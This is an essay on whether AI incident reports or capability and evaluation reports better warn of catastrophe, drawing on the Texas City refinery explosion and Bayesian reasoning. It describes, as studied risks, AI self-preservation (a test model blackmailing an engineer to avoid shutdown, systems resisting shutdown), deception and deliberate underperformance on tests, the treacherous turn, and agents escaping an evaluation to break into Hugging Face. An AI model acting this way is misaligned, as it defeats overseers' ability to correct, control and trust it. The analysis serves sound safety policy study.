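# Capability and evaluation reports as early warning of AI catastrophe when incidents give none

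## Incidents, capability reports and what makes an indicator lead

Governments can learn about danger from artificial intelligence (AI) by collecting reports of harm and reports of what AI companies are building. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists several harms from recent years: a $25.6 million financial scam, the accidental deletion of all of a company's code, and help with planning attacks that used explosives. Reports of the second kind can include the computing power used to build a new model and the model's scores on tests of dangerous skills. Which kind of report warns earlier and more reliably matters most if a catastrophe would come without smaller accidents before it.

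Accident reporting is the older practice. The United States has reporting systems for aviation, nuclear power, rail and medicine, and engineers in those fields have learned much of what they know about safety from failures. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) called for such a system for AI in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested. They also argued that policy should draw on modelling, simulation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) as well as observed harms.

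### From training run to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Its development starts with pretraining, in which a neural network, a program with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, a training procedure adjusts the numbers to make later predictions slightly better. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. Developers measure the computation used in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations, and progress by the pretraining loss, which falls as the predictions improve.

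A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further, usually on examples of good answers (fine-tuning) and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task (such as fixing a program), a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of a model's skill at long tasks comes from reinforcement learning.

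Developers can begin testing a model while they are still training it. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) may reveal little about a model that has not yet been fine-tuned. But developers can already measure how well the model predicts text in a particular field, such as biology. Later they run automated question sets, which are quick, and studies in which people attempt part of a dangerous task with and without the model's help, which are slow but give stronger evidence.

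Before releasing a new model, a company often uses it internally to write code or run experiments. Release then makes it available to customers, or to anyone if the company publishes the model's files. These stages overlap, since staff test and use unfinished versions and training often continues after release. There is still something to report at every stage, and the number of people who could already be harmed grows from one stage to the next.

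| Stage | What a developer could report | Where harm could already occur |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Planned and actual computing power; the loss as it falls | Almost nowhere |
| Reinforcement learning | Further computing power; scores of unfinished versions; odd behaviour during training | Any outside system the training tasks can reach |
| Testing | Scores, test methods, misbehaviour | Outside the company, if a test escapes its enclosure |
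| Internal use | What work the model does, what systems it can reach, which actions monitors blocked | The company's own systems, and others through them |
| Release | Final test results; harms and near misses among users | Anywhere |

By the time the first customer can complain, the developer has had months of information that it could have passed on. But a report due only at release may arrive after the danger has begun, because the developer may already be using the model internally.

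### Incidents, near misses and hard cases

Wei and Heim found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and legislators have since defined the term in different ways. Wei and Heim's working definition covers both events that caused harm and events that could have. Separating the two makes it easier to compare kinds of warning. Here, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, and a near miss is one in which an AI system could have caused serious harm but did not. A capability report is a developer's report of a training run, the computing power behind it or the results of capability tests, whether or not anyone has been harmed.

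Some events are hard to classify as either incidents or capability results. Suppose that, during a test, a model threatens to expose a fictional engineer's affair unless he cancels a plan to switch it off. Wei and Heim list a demonstration that models are capable of blackmail alongside the scam and the deleted code, which shows how easily the categories are confused. The American Petroleum Institute's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022) offers a useful way to separate them. It covers leaks and also any undesired event that "under slightly different circumstances" could have caused one. For the blackmail test to hurt somebody, the engineer, the affair and the mailbox would all have to be real. Those are not slight differences, so the test result belongs in a capability report, even though it concerns the model's propensity (what it tends to do) more than its ability.

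If the same model had escaped its test environment and reached a real mailbox before staff cut the connection, that would have been a near miss. An event that does damage is an incident, however it started. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR investigated the break-in the following month.

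Wei and Heim also distinguish events from the conditions that make them possible. A flaw in a system is a hazard, and it becomes more pressing once the system enters an environment where the flaw matters. An unused way around a model's safeguards is a hazard in this sense, and so is a dangerous capability. No definition settles every case. If a user asks for help with a weapon, receives it and then does nothing, nobody can say for certain how close the event came to harm.

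### Texas City

The terms "leading" and "lagging" are common in process safety, the branch of engineering that tries to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases at plants that handle dangerous materials. The field's standard cautionary example is the explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005, which killed 15 people and injured more than 170.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial chemical accidents, found that workers restarting a 170-foot tower, which separates light hydrocarbons from heavy ones, pumped in flammable liquid for over three hours and let none out. Shortly after one o'clock, the control system showed 7.9 feet of liquid in the tower when the true depth was 158 feet. The separate high-level alarm never sounded. When the tower overflowed, relief valves opened for six minutes and sent the liquid to a disposal drum,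 a 1950s design with a stack that opened to the air instead of to a flare. The liquid shot out of the stack, evaporated as it fell and caught fire, most likely from the backfire of an idling pickup truck. The people killed were contractors who had been working in and around trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the drum.

The site had been doing well by the measure that BP's managers watched. Hopkins (2009) notes in *Thinking about process safety indicators* that its rate of recordable injuries was a third of the industry average, and that BP paid the whole workforce a bonus in 2004 because the rate had improved so much. That July, the refinery's managers presented a "best ever" injury rate to the head of BP's refining business. Three workers died at the site the same year. The official federal injury rate leaves out deaths, and BP's own version counted a death the same as an injury.

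Measures of the plant itself were poor. On the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's recommendation, BP set up an outside panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker, usually called the Baker Panel. The panel reported 399 losses of containment (escapes of material from pipes and vessels) at Texas City in 2002, 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004 (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). Overdue equipment inspections had fallen since 2002 but still stood at 1,788 in 2004. The Chemical Safety Board found that staff closed 95% of process-safety repairs and other follow-up actions on time in 2002, but only 79% in 2004. BP had removed that measure from its bonus formula in 2003.

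People at the refinery knew much of this. A business plan dated 15 March 2005, eight days before the explosion, warned that the site would likely "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". BP executives had considered intervening but, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, held back because injury rates had improved. The federal workplace safety agency made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates, which left less attention for rare disasters at sites with low ones. The injury count was worse than useless, because people with the power to intervene took it as reassurance.

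It failed because falls and explosions have different causes. A worker falls when a ladder slips, while a tower overflows when gauges go unrepaired and nobody checks the flow out against the flow in. Hopkins traces part of the confusion to Heinrich's triangle, a diagram with a few major accidents at the top and many minor ones below. Readers often take it to mean that minor accidents are precursors of major ones. Hopkins cites the safety researcher Andrew Hale, who regards this as a misreading. A count of small accidents predicts large ones only where the same failures produce both. Leaks at Texas City met that condition, because a fire of this kind begins as a leak, but sprained ankles did not. Likewise, a count of deepfakes and chatbot errors may rise because more people use AI products, and it need not track how well the newest model can help someone build a weapon.

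### Leading by degrees

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before the harm in question, while a lagging indicator changes only after that harm has occurred. The lesson usually drawn from the Texas City refinery explosion is that BP relied on lagging indicators. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2012) said in slides for a public hearing that lagging indicators allow changes only after something has gone wrong.

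Hopkins thinks this misses the point. BP's injury rate failed because it measured the wrong hazard, and a leading indicator of slips and falls would have been no better. The Baker Panel itself recommended that BP adopt a combined count of fires, explosions, leaks and process-related injuries, and it classed leaks as lagging. Yet leaks rose years before the explosion. A leak comes after the pipe corrodes and before the fire, so whether it counts as "leading" depends on which harm one has in mind and how early in the chain of causes one starts.

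He prefers to sort indicators by where they come from. A refinery can record what share of its alarms staff test on schedule, what share fail when tested, and how many fail in use. In his view, failures in use are the most telling because each one brings the plant closer to disaster. Where they are too rare to form a rate, he thinks managers should measure an earlier stage, going back only as far as they must to find something they can count. His example of harm frequent enough to count directly is Chinese coal mining, which by his figure killed well over 10,000 miners a year. If the mines held more safety audits but deaths did not fall, nobody could claim that safety had improved.

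Incident reports are useful where incidents are common, but they stop working when incidents are too rare to give a meaningful rate. A single refinery may go many years without a death, so its death rate means little, although the rate for the whole industry is worth watching. An AI catastrophe that has never happened has no rate, even across the whole industry, so anyone who wants a measurement has to measure something that would come before it.

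The oil industry eventually adopted a standard that treats leading and lagging as a matter of degree. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022), the Board asked for a standard because of its findings at Texas City. The American Petroleum Institute then produced *Process Safety Performance Indicators for the Refining and Petrochemical Industries* (2010), known as RP 754. Keim's *API Presentation to U.S. CSB Panel Discussion* (2012) describes the standard's four tiers as a continuum from the most lagging indicators to the most leading. The AI column below is an analogy and isn't part of the standard.

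| Tier | In a refinery | Rough counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Losses of containment with greater consequences | Severe incident |
| 2 | Losses of containment with lesser consequences | Minor incident |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems: a process outside its safe limits, an inspection result outside the accepted range | Near miss; a test score beyond a limit fixed in advance |
| 4 | Operating discipline and management: training on schedule, follow-up actions closed | Whether the company ran its tests on time and acted on the results |

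The standard precisely defines Tier 1 and 2 events and sets a common rate for them, which is the number of events multiplied by 200,000 (roughly the hours that 100 people work in a year) and divided by the total hours worked. Keim explains that plants differ too much for Tiers 3 and 4 to be standardized in this way, so each company picks measures that suit its own hazards. The current edition of the American Petroleum Institute's *Recommended Practice 754* therefore describes Tiers 1 and 2 as suitable for nationwide public reporting and Tiers 3 and 4 as intended for use inside individual facilities. An AI law on the same pattern would give governments the most lagging information and leave the earliest with the company. Capability reports instead give governments the earliest information, but they are harder to compare because no two developers test in quite the same way.

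The analogy is also imperfect because process-safety indicators mostly measure whether the controls work, while a dangerous-capability evaluation measures how large the hazard is. Such an evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. It is more like the level gauge on the tower than a log of failed alarms. A high reading is not in itself a failure, because strong safeguards may still prevent harm. But a gauge stuck at 7.9 feet is worse than no gauge, because it leads the operators to keep pumping.

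### Five tests for an indicator

An indicator's value as a warning depends on its lead time, sensitivity, false-alarm rate and resistance to manipulation, and on whether anyone can act on it.

Lead time is the time between a warning reaching someone who can act and the harm becoming possible. A refinery is dangerous from the day it opens, so the explosion is the only natural end point for measuring lead time there. Measured that way, the business plan gave eight days of warning and the count of leaks gave about two years. For AI, lead time ends earlier, when a model capable of the harm exists and someone inside or outside the company can use it. An indicator that changes only at release may therefore have no lead time.

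An indicator's sensitivity is the probability that it raises an alarm if the danger is real, and its false-alarm rate is the probability that it raises one if the danger is not. Accident investigations can suggest which signs to look for, but they are a poor guide to false alarms. According to research by Barry Turner that Hopkins cites, warning signs precede virtually every major accident. Studies of that kind start from accidents, so they leave out the refineries that had rising leaks and worried managers but never blew up.

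People can manipulate an indicator without lying. Hopkins points out that a manager who has to train more people can shorten the course in good conscience, whereas understating the number of failed valves takes some dishonesty. The choice of definition can also change the figure. The Baker Panel found that BP's Toledo refinery counted overdue pipe inspections by individual measuring point and reported about 1,800, while the Carson refinery counted whole piping systems, each with many such points, and reported about 360. Fear of blame matters too. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, three of eight earlier releases from the Texas City disposal system appeared in no BP database. An AI company has similar latitude because it decides how much effort to put into bringing out a model's full ability, so a half-hearted test can produce a reassuring score even when every statement in the report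 is true.

A warning is also of little use unless it reaches someone with the authority, money and motive to respond, preferably with a response already planned. BP counted its leaks but did little about them. When the refinery manager's superiors ordered a 25% budget cut for 2005, he objected and got less than half of it reversed.

### What an alarm is worth

Sensitivity and false alarms combine in a way that intuition handles badly, and a worked example helps. The numbers are illustrative and describe no real test. Suppose that 2% of new models have some catastrophic capability. A test raises an alarm for 90% of the models that have it and for 10% of those that do not. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a model with an alarm is dangerous:

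P(danger given alarm) = (0.02 × 0.90) ÷ (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 0.018 ÷ 0.116 ≈ 0.155

The alarm raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 2% to a little over 15%. Out of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous, and 18 of those set off the alarm. Of the 980 harmless models, 98 also set it off, so only 18 of the 116 alarms come from dangerous models.

An alarm that is wrong more than five times in six may still be worth having. A 15% chance of catastrophe would justify further tests, tighter security and perhaps a delay, though it would be weak grounds for a permanent ban. In this example, reducing false alarms helps more than raising sensitivity. Perfect sensitivity would raise the share of alarms that are correct only to about 17%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to about 65%. If a second test with the original error rates also raised an alarm, the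 chance of catastrophe would be about 62%, provided the two tests erred independently, which they would not if they shared a blind spot.

Silence is evidence by the same arithmetic. If the test raises no alarm, the chance of danger drops from 2% to about 0.2%, because a dangerous model would probably have set it off. That reassurance comes entirely from the difference between the two cases. Take instead an indicator that stays silent 95% of the time when the danger is real and 95% of the time when it is not:

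P(danger given silence) = (0.02 × 0.95) ÷ (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.95) = 0.02

If an indicator is just as likely to show no incidents when a catastrophe is coming as when it is not, a record without incidents does not change the probability of catastrophe, however long or careful the record is. The injury rate at Texas City was close to this kind of indicator, since it could stay low whether or not the tower's gauges worked. The Baker Panel warned more generally that time without a process accident does not necessarily mean that all is well and may breed complacency.

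An absence of AI incidents is not evidence of safety if no smaller harms of the same kind would precede the catastrophe, because a quiet year would then be equally likely whether or not the danger existed. If the danger would instead cause visible smaller accidents half the time, and there would be none without it, a quiet year would lower the estimated probability of the danger from 2% to about 1%.

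## Sudden and gradual failure, and the argument for capability reports

Whether smaller harms would come before an AI catastrophe depends on how the catastrophe would happen. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than people) causes an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions caused by AI weaken economies, governments and public trust until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

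The decisive hypothesis is about how abrupt the final event is, but what comes before that event matters more to someone reading incident reports. A takeover could take only a day and still follow ten widely reported failed attempts. Here, "sudden failure" therefore means a catastrophe with no smaller harms of the same kind before it, and "gradual failure" means one that builds up from many small harms or losses of human influence.

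### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives the best-known account of sudden failure. In his story, AI systems drive trucks and fly military drones, and occasionally one crashes into traffic or fires at civilians. Investigators blame the software's poor judgement, engineers make it smarter, and accidents become rarer. After years of such data, people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research group then tests a much more general AI in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, where it behaves better as its intelligence grows. When the researchers let it out, it turns against them.

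Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn. While the AI is weak, it has reason to cooperate, because its developers could shut it down if it showed hostile aims. Once it is strong enough, it strikes "without warning or provocation". The Alignment Forum entry *Treacherous Turn* ties the change to the AI's ability to take what it wants by force and to resist attempts to shut it down or change its goals.

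The AI need not have plotted from the start. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. For a long time the only way to do that is to be helpful, so it becomes more helpful as it becomes more capable. Eventually it is clever enough to work out that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Its goal never changed, so its past behaviour would not have revealed the problem.

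The incident record in the story has plenty of entries, but it is misleading because accidents fall as the danger rises, much as injuries fell at Texas City. Bostrom adds that an AI might even malfunction on purpose, in some reassuring way, to deceive the engineers who examine the failure into trusting the next system more.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking whether people will recognise that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, is close. He begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which groups of three students filled in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Five of the eight groups did nothing about it, even when they were coughing. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time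 when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but people leave when it rings because they know that everyone else has heard it too. He predicts that no sign of AGI will prompt people to act together in this way, because they will be able to explain away each one. For example, when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned as much about how easy chess was as about how far AI had come.

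Even the people closest to a breakthrough can fail to foresee it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky also points out that Fermi had changed his mind by three months before his reactor ran, because he could see how to do it, while hardly anyone outside the project knew. This is an argument for capability reports, since insiders do learn things early and a government can't use knowledge it never receives. But insiders may learn them only months ahead, and others will dispute what they say.

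### Failure without an accident

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe that requires neither hostile AI nor a leap in AI ability. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without human work. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, every company and ministry has a reason to use it, and those that hold back fall behind.

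People then lose their wages and the bargaining power that came with them. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to listen to citizens who no longer fund it. Losses in one area also spread to others, since companies that grow rich from automation can lobby for laws that favour more of it. In the worst case, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people can't afford to live. In a milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, humans make fewer and fewer of the decisions that matter, but they stay comfortable and GDP grows quickly, so the change would look like prosperity to the people living through it.

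The first half of Christiano (2019), *What failure looks like*, describes a failure with a similar ending but a different cause. Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, argues that machine learning is best at goals that are easy to measure. It can persuade a voter more easily than it can help the voter work out what is true, and it can reduce reported crimes more easily than it can prevent crime. As AI takes over more of the work, companies, police forces and legislatures get better at hitting targets that mean less and less. People do get richer for a while, so educated observers disagree about whether anything is wrong, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something is.

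Almost none of this would enter an incident database. If a bank replaces its loan officers with software that makes better loans, there is no AI accident to report. The number of reported incidents might even fall, since Christiano expects automated institutions to become good at suppressing complaints.

Kasirzadeh's scenario would produce far more incidents. It is set in 2040, when deepfakes have made sensible public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments busy with their own crises fail to coordinate a response. Almost every step is an incident, so the difficulty is recognising their combined effect. An official who reads about deepfakes and another who reads about botnets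 may never realise that both problems are weakening the same society. Kasirzadeh therefore proposes a network of monitoring bodies in different sectors that share what they find, as financial regulators do when they watch for risks to the whole system. She would pair it with central oversight of the most advanced AI development, to deal with decisive risks.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, thinks people would not let all this happen. He criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for including only feedback that makes matters worse and ignoring that people would organise against a change that was ruining them. He expects serious conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives, because people act on what they believe is coming. Kulveit et al. partly answer this objection by predicting that those who resist will lose out to those who don't, and Christiano expects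 the same of countries that slow down. If Jedlička is right, gradual failure would be conspicuous, with protests and political fights, but incident databases don't collect these.

### A breakdown after many small repairs

The second half of Christiano's essay describes a failure that builds gradually and ends suddenly. Training selects systems that perform well, and a system that seeks influence will perform well to gain it. Training may therefore produce some such systems without anyone noticing. Early on they make themselves useful, but occasionally one fails badly. For example, an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears, or a law-enforcement system defends itself when officials try to shut it down. People fix each problem, but society eventually depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Then a war or a natural disaster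 sets off a few failures, which cause others.

Christiano points out that if people become good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one before the breakdown. The incident record would then stay reassuring while dependence on AI grew.

| Picture | What happens first | In an incident record | In capability reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treacherous turn (Bostrom) | AI grows stronger and behaves well | Accidents, becoming rarer | Rising ability, good behaviour |
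| Accumulated harm (Kasirzadeh) | Fraud, cyberattacks, job losses, distrust | Many entries, scattered across sectors | Some of the abilities involved, but not how the harms combine |
| Lost influence (Kulveit and colleagues; Christiano, first half) | Institutions hand work and decisions to AI | Very little | Steady progress with no obvious danger point |
| Correlated breakdown (Christiano, second half) | Small failures that people fix | Small entries, perhaps no medium-sized ones | Rising ability, but not how much depends on it |

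### Warning shots

A warning shot is an incident or near miss alarming enough to change what people do about AI but short of catastrophe. Early writing on AI safety often assumed that there would be none. *Preparing for a Warning Shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this assumption now looks weaker for three reasons. AI abilities are uneven, so an AI might be good enough to steal money but not to hide the theft. Progress may be slower than early writers feared, and if it comes in small steps, some system may attempt a takeover before any system can succeed. Developers also keep changing their models, and an AI that expects them to retrain it soon has less reason to wait. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the sort of event this view predicts.

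People still have to take the event as a warning. A comment on *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern, who calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Since nothing terrible happened, anyone who wants to can call it a minor bug and patch it.

Soares (2022) argues in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* that even an obvious warning might achieve little. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had advised colleagues in early 2021 to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. His test case was gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. COVID-19 had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, and the commercial interests behind the research were tiny. Yet nearly two years later there was nothing close to a global ban. If governments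 could not ban this research, he saw little reason to expect them to restrain AI, where the profits are enormous and the danger is harder to explain.

Some commenters on the post thought he was drawing too much from one case, since states have kept nuclear weapons from spreading quickly, destroyed most chemical weapons and banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Another commenter recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg's conclusion that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them, but people do want AI. Others said that governments were the wrong audience and that a warning shot could still persuade AI companies to adopt particular safety methods.

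Wain-Hobson, in *Caring, the problem within*, has since credited an executive order from President Trump with progress on the test case, dangerous gain-of-function research. By his count it took 13 years, and Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia had not followed. This progress weakens Soares's claim that warnings achieve nothing, but warnings that take 13 years to produce action would be useless for AI. James, Dharmadhikari and Leklem looked at 21 biosecurity events and found that people usually recognised the warnings but rarely turned them into binding rules. Their study was a hackathon project, so it adds only a little evidence.

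*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) lists the conditions an event must meet to work as a warning shot. It has to happen early enough, come quickly, and shock and surprise people. People also have to blame AI and respond by wanting less of it, and somebody needs to have a policy ready. A pandemic that started with AI help could easily fail to meet the condition that people blame AI. Scientists still don't agree on where COVID-19 came from, and a pathogen designed with AI might carry no trace of it. The pandemic could also make people want more AI, to find treatments. Past cyberattacks suggest that public reaction depends more on ordinary inconvenience than on the attackers' technical skill. In 2015 attackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security field took much notice. In 2021 a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline didn't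 reach the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped pumping, drivers in the southeastern United States queued for petrol, and the White House got involved.

This also counts against capability reports. If a pandemic does not move a government to act, a number in a technical report is unlikely to. Reports do have one advantage over accidents, because officials can decide in advance what they will do when a score passes a certain level.

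### What a clean record proves

Suppose that none of these warnings has come and that AI has never caused a catastrophe. Medicine has a standard way to measure how much comfort such a record should give. If each of n trials has the same probability p of disaster, and the trials are independent, the chance of no disasters at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5%:

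(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and drug-safety specialists use it when no cases of a side effect appear in a trial. The rule gives an upper limit, not a best guess. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

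Now take one million deployments of AI systems without a catastrophe. The bound is 3/1,000,000, and at that rate we would expect three catastrophes in the next million deployments. To be 95% confident that the chance of any catastrophe in the next million was at most about 1%, we would need a record of 300 million deployments without one.

The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed a bad outcome. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers who find no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. An AI waiting for a better opportunity would look harmless in any short study.

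A bigger problem is that the trials may not be independent. If the danger lies in a model's goals, a million deployments of one model are closer to one trial than to a million, because every copy has the same goals. If the million deployments came from 30 models, n would be 30, and the bound would rise from three in a million to about 10%.

The bound fails if later models differ in kind from earlier ones, just as a drug trial in adults sets no limit on the drug's effects in newborn babies, however many adults took part. People who believe in the treacherous turn say that models strong enough to take over differ in this way from models that are too weak. There have been no trials with a model strong enough to succeed, so any rate from 0% to 100% for such models fits the data. Believers can therefore accept every figure in the clean record without changing their minds. Answering them would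 take evidence that stronger models will behave like weaker ones, which a record of only weaker models can't provide.

### Five premises

The case for capability reports starts from this gap. It has five premises:

1. Some catastrophes would come without smaller harms of the same kind before them.
2. Every such catastrophe requires AI with certain capabilities.
3. Developers can measure those capabilities before they do harm.
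4. The results reach people outside the company in time.
5. Those people can act on the results.

If all five premises are true, capability reports can warn of catastrophes that incident reports would miss. If premise 1 is false, capability reports may still give earlier warning, but incident reports would also give some. If any of the other four is false, capability reports may be accurate and still do no good. Premise 3 depends on how well computing power, pretraining loss and test scores track danger, premise 4 largely on the law, and premise 5 on whether anyone has a plan and the authority to act. Premises 1 and 2 concern the catastrophes themselves.

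### Premise 1: no harmful precursors

Mass harm has occurred at least once without smaller harms of the same kind before it. A database of nuclear bombings would have been empty until 6 August 1945, when the United States destroyed Hiroshima. As Yudkowsky notes, most of the world learned from the headlines that such weapons existed. Fermi's chain reaction in 1942 and a test explosion in New Mexico three weeks before the attack had been earlier signs of the capability, but both were secret. The bombing shows that a new capability can do enormous damage the first time someone uses it on people. Because the bombing was deliberate, it isn't evidence that AI would betray anyone.

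Barry Turner's research found warning signs before virtually every major accident. An objector could cite this against Premise 1, but the premise allows for warning signs that are not harms, such as worrying test results, odd behaviour during training and nervous engineers. A developer could put all of these in a capability report.

A better objection is that real AI systems are clumsy. A treacherous turn requires an AI that understands its situation, hides its aims from everyone and makes no serious mistake until it can win. Some systems misbehave openly and get caught, which is evidence that at least some won't manage this. It is weaker evidence about later systems, because developers train away the misbehaviour they can see and leave any that is hidden.

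Critics also object that the treacherous turn is unfalsifiable, because its believers treat good behaviour as a sign of deception. Some may argue that way, but the theory implies only that good behaviour is weak evidence of safety, since honest and deceptive systems would both show it. Proof that the AI is too weak to carry out a treacherous turn would count against an imminent one.

Premise 1 uses the word "some", so it doesn't require sudden failure to be the most likely kind. A modest chance is enough, as a made-up example shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI is on course for catastrophe. Half of that chance comes from gradual failure, which causes smaller harms first nine times out of ten, and half from sudden failure, which never does. If no smaller harms appear, the chance of catastrophe drops to about 6%, which is reassuring, but sudden failure now accounts for 91% of the remaining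 risk. The longer an honest incident record stays clean, the larger the share of the remaining risk that comes from failures the record couldn't have shown.

### Premise 2: catastrophe needs capability

Premise 2 is trivial in one sense, because an AI can't do what it is unable to do. It is useful only if someone can say beforehand which abilities to look for. For a treacherous turn, the obvious candidates are abilities that would help an AI overpower people or resist being shut down, such as hacking, deception, long-term planning and copying itself to other computers.

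Any such list may be incomplete. Bostrom says it would be "hubristic" to suppose that people could anticipate every strategy of a very advanced AI, and the sponsor with electrodes in his brain was his example of a route that nobody had considered. But even an unforeseen plan would probably draw on familiar skills such as programming, persuasion and planning, which is a reason to measure general ability as well as specific dangers. Even then, evaluators may not recognise the dangerous level in advance.

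How capable an AI must be to cause a catastrophe also depends on the world around it. In Christiano's breakdown, society passes the point of no recovery partly because it has handed over its power stations, police and armies to AI. The same model might be fatal only in a country that couldn't switch it off. Kasirzadeh likewise expects a modest shock to be enough to cause a catastrophe once institutions are fragile. A capability threshold that was safe one year could therefore be too high ten years later, even if models hadn't improved.

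There may also be no single AI to test. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, many systems do limited damage in different places, and none of them could end civilisation alone. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which classifies risks by their features, lists the AI competency involved in gradual loss of control as "variable". Premise 2 therefore holds fairly well for a takeover by a powerful AI but poorly for gradual failure. The argument covers only catastrophes without harmful precursors, but these could include the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

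### Capability and propensity

Even where premise 2 holds, a capability is only one of the conditions for a catastrophe. Whether an AI causes the harm it is capable of depends on its own propensity or a user's intent, on who has access to the model, and on whether the safeguards work.

Two hypothetical models can help design a dangerous virus. The more capable one runs only on its developer's computers, refuses such requests, and is available only to customers whose identity the developer has checked. The other is slightly less capable, but its developer has published its files, so anyone can download it and train it to stop refusing. The second model may well be more dangerous, though a table of test scores would rank it lower.

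Developers should try to measure propensity as well as capability, but a treacherous AI would hide its propensities. In Bostrom's scenario, researchers test their AI's behaviour and get excellent results. Propensity can also change with circumstances. The influence-seeking systems Christiano describes behave well as long as people could recover from their misbehaviour, and then their incentives change. Misuse depends on the user's intention, which no test of the model reveals.

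A lack of capability is more reassuring than good behavior or a clean record, because an AI that can't break out of its sandbox won't, whatever it wants. But a low score can also occur when testers don't try hard enough to draw out a capability, and an AI with something to hide might underperform on purpose.

A high score proves much less. It should lead officials to ask who can use the model, what it is connected to and how well its safeguards have held up. Capable but harmless models will also score high, so capability reports inevitably produce false alarms. Developers can reduce the number of false alarms by reporting access and safeguards along with the scores.

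### Measuring dependence

Even an accurate capability score could miss gradual failure. Suppose two countries use the same model, one to help judges find precedents and the other to decide cases, with a judge signing the result. The capability report would be the same for both, although people in the second country have given up much more control. Even if AI progress stopped tomorrow, institutions could keep handing over decisions for years without any model crossing a new capability threshold.

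Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose measuring human influence directly. In the economy, researchers could track labour's share of GDP, with AI's share counted separately, as well as the fraction of major company decisions made by AI systems and how much money those systems spend unsupervised. In culture, they could measure how much popular content comes mainly from AI and how many people form close relationships with it. In politics, they could track AI's role in courts, policy and the security services, as well as the complexity of new laws, because people need to understand laws to control them.

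These measures have problems too. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has an outside reference point for how well an economy or a state serves people, or knows where the tipping points are. It is also hard to tell whether AI is helping people or replacing them. A doctor who accepts 99% of an AI's recommendations may be using an excellent tool or may have stopped making decisions, and the percentage alone doesn't show which. Employers, courts and statistical offices hold most of the data, so a law that requires reports only from AI developers would miss it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* similarly places much of the management of this risk downstream, in how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their needs.

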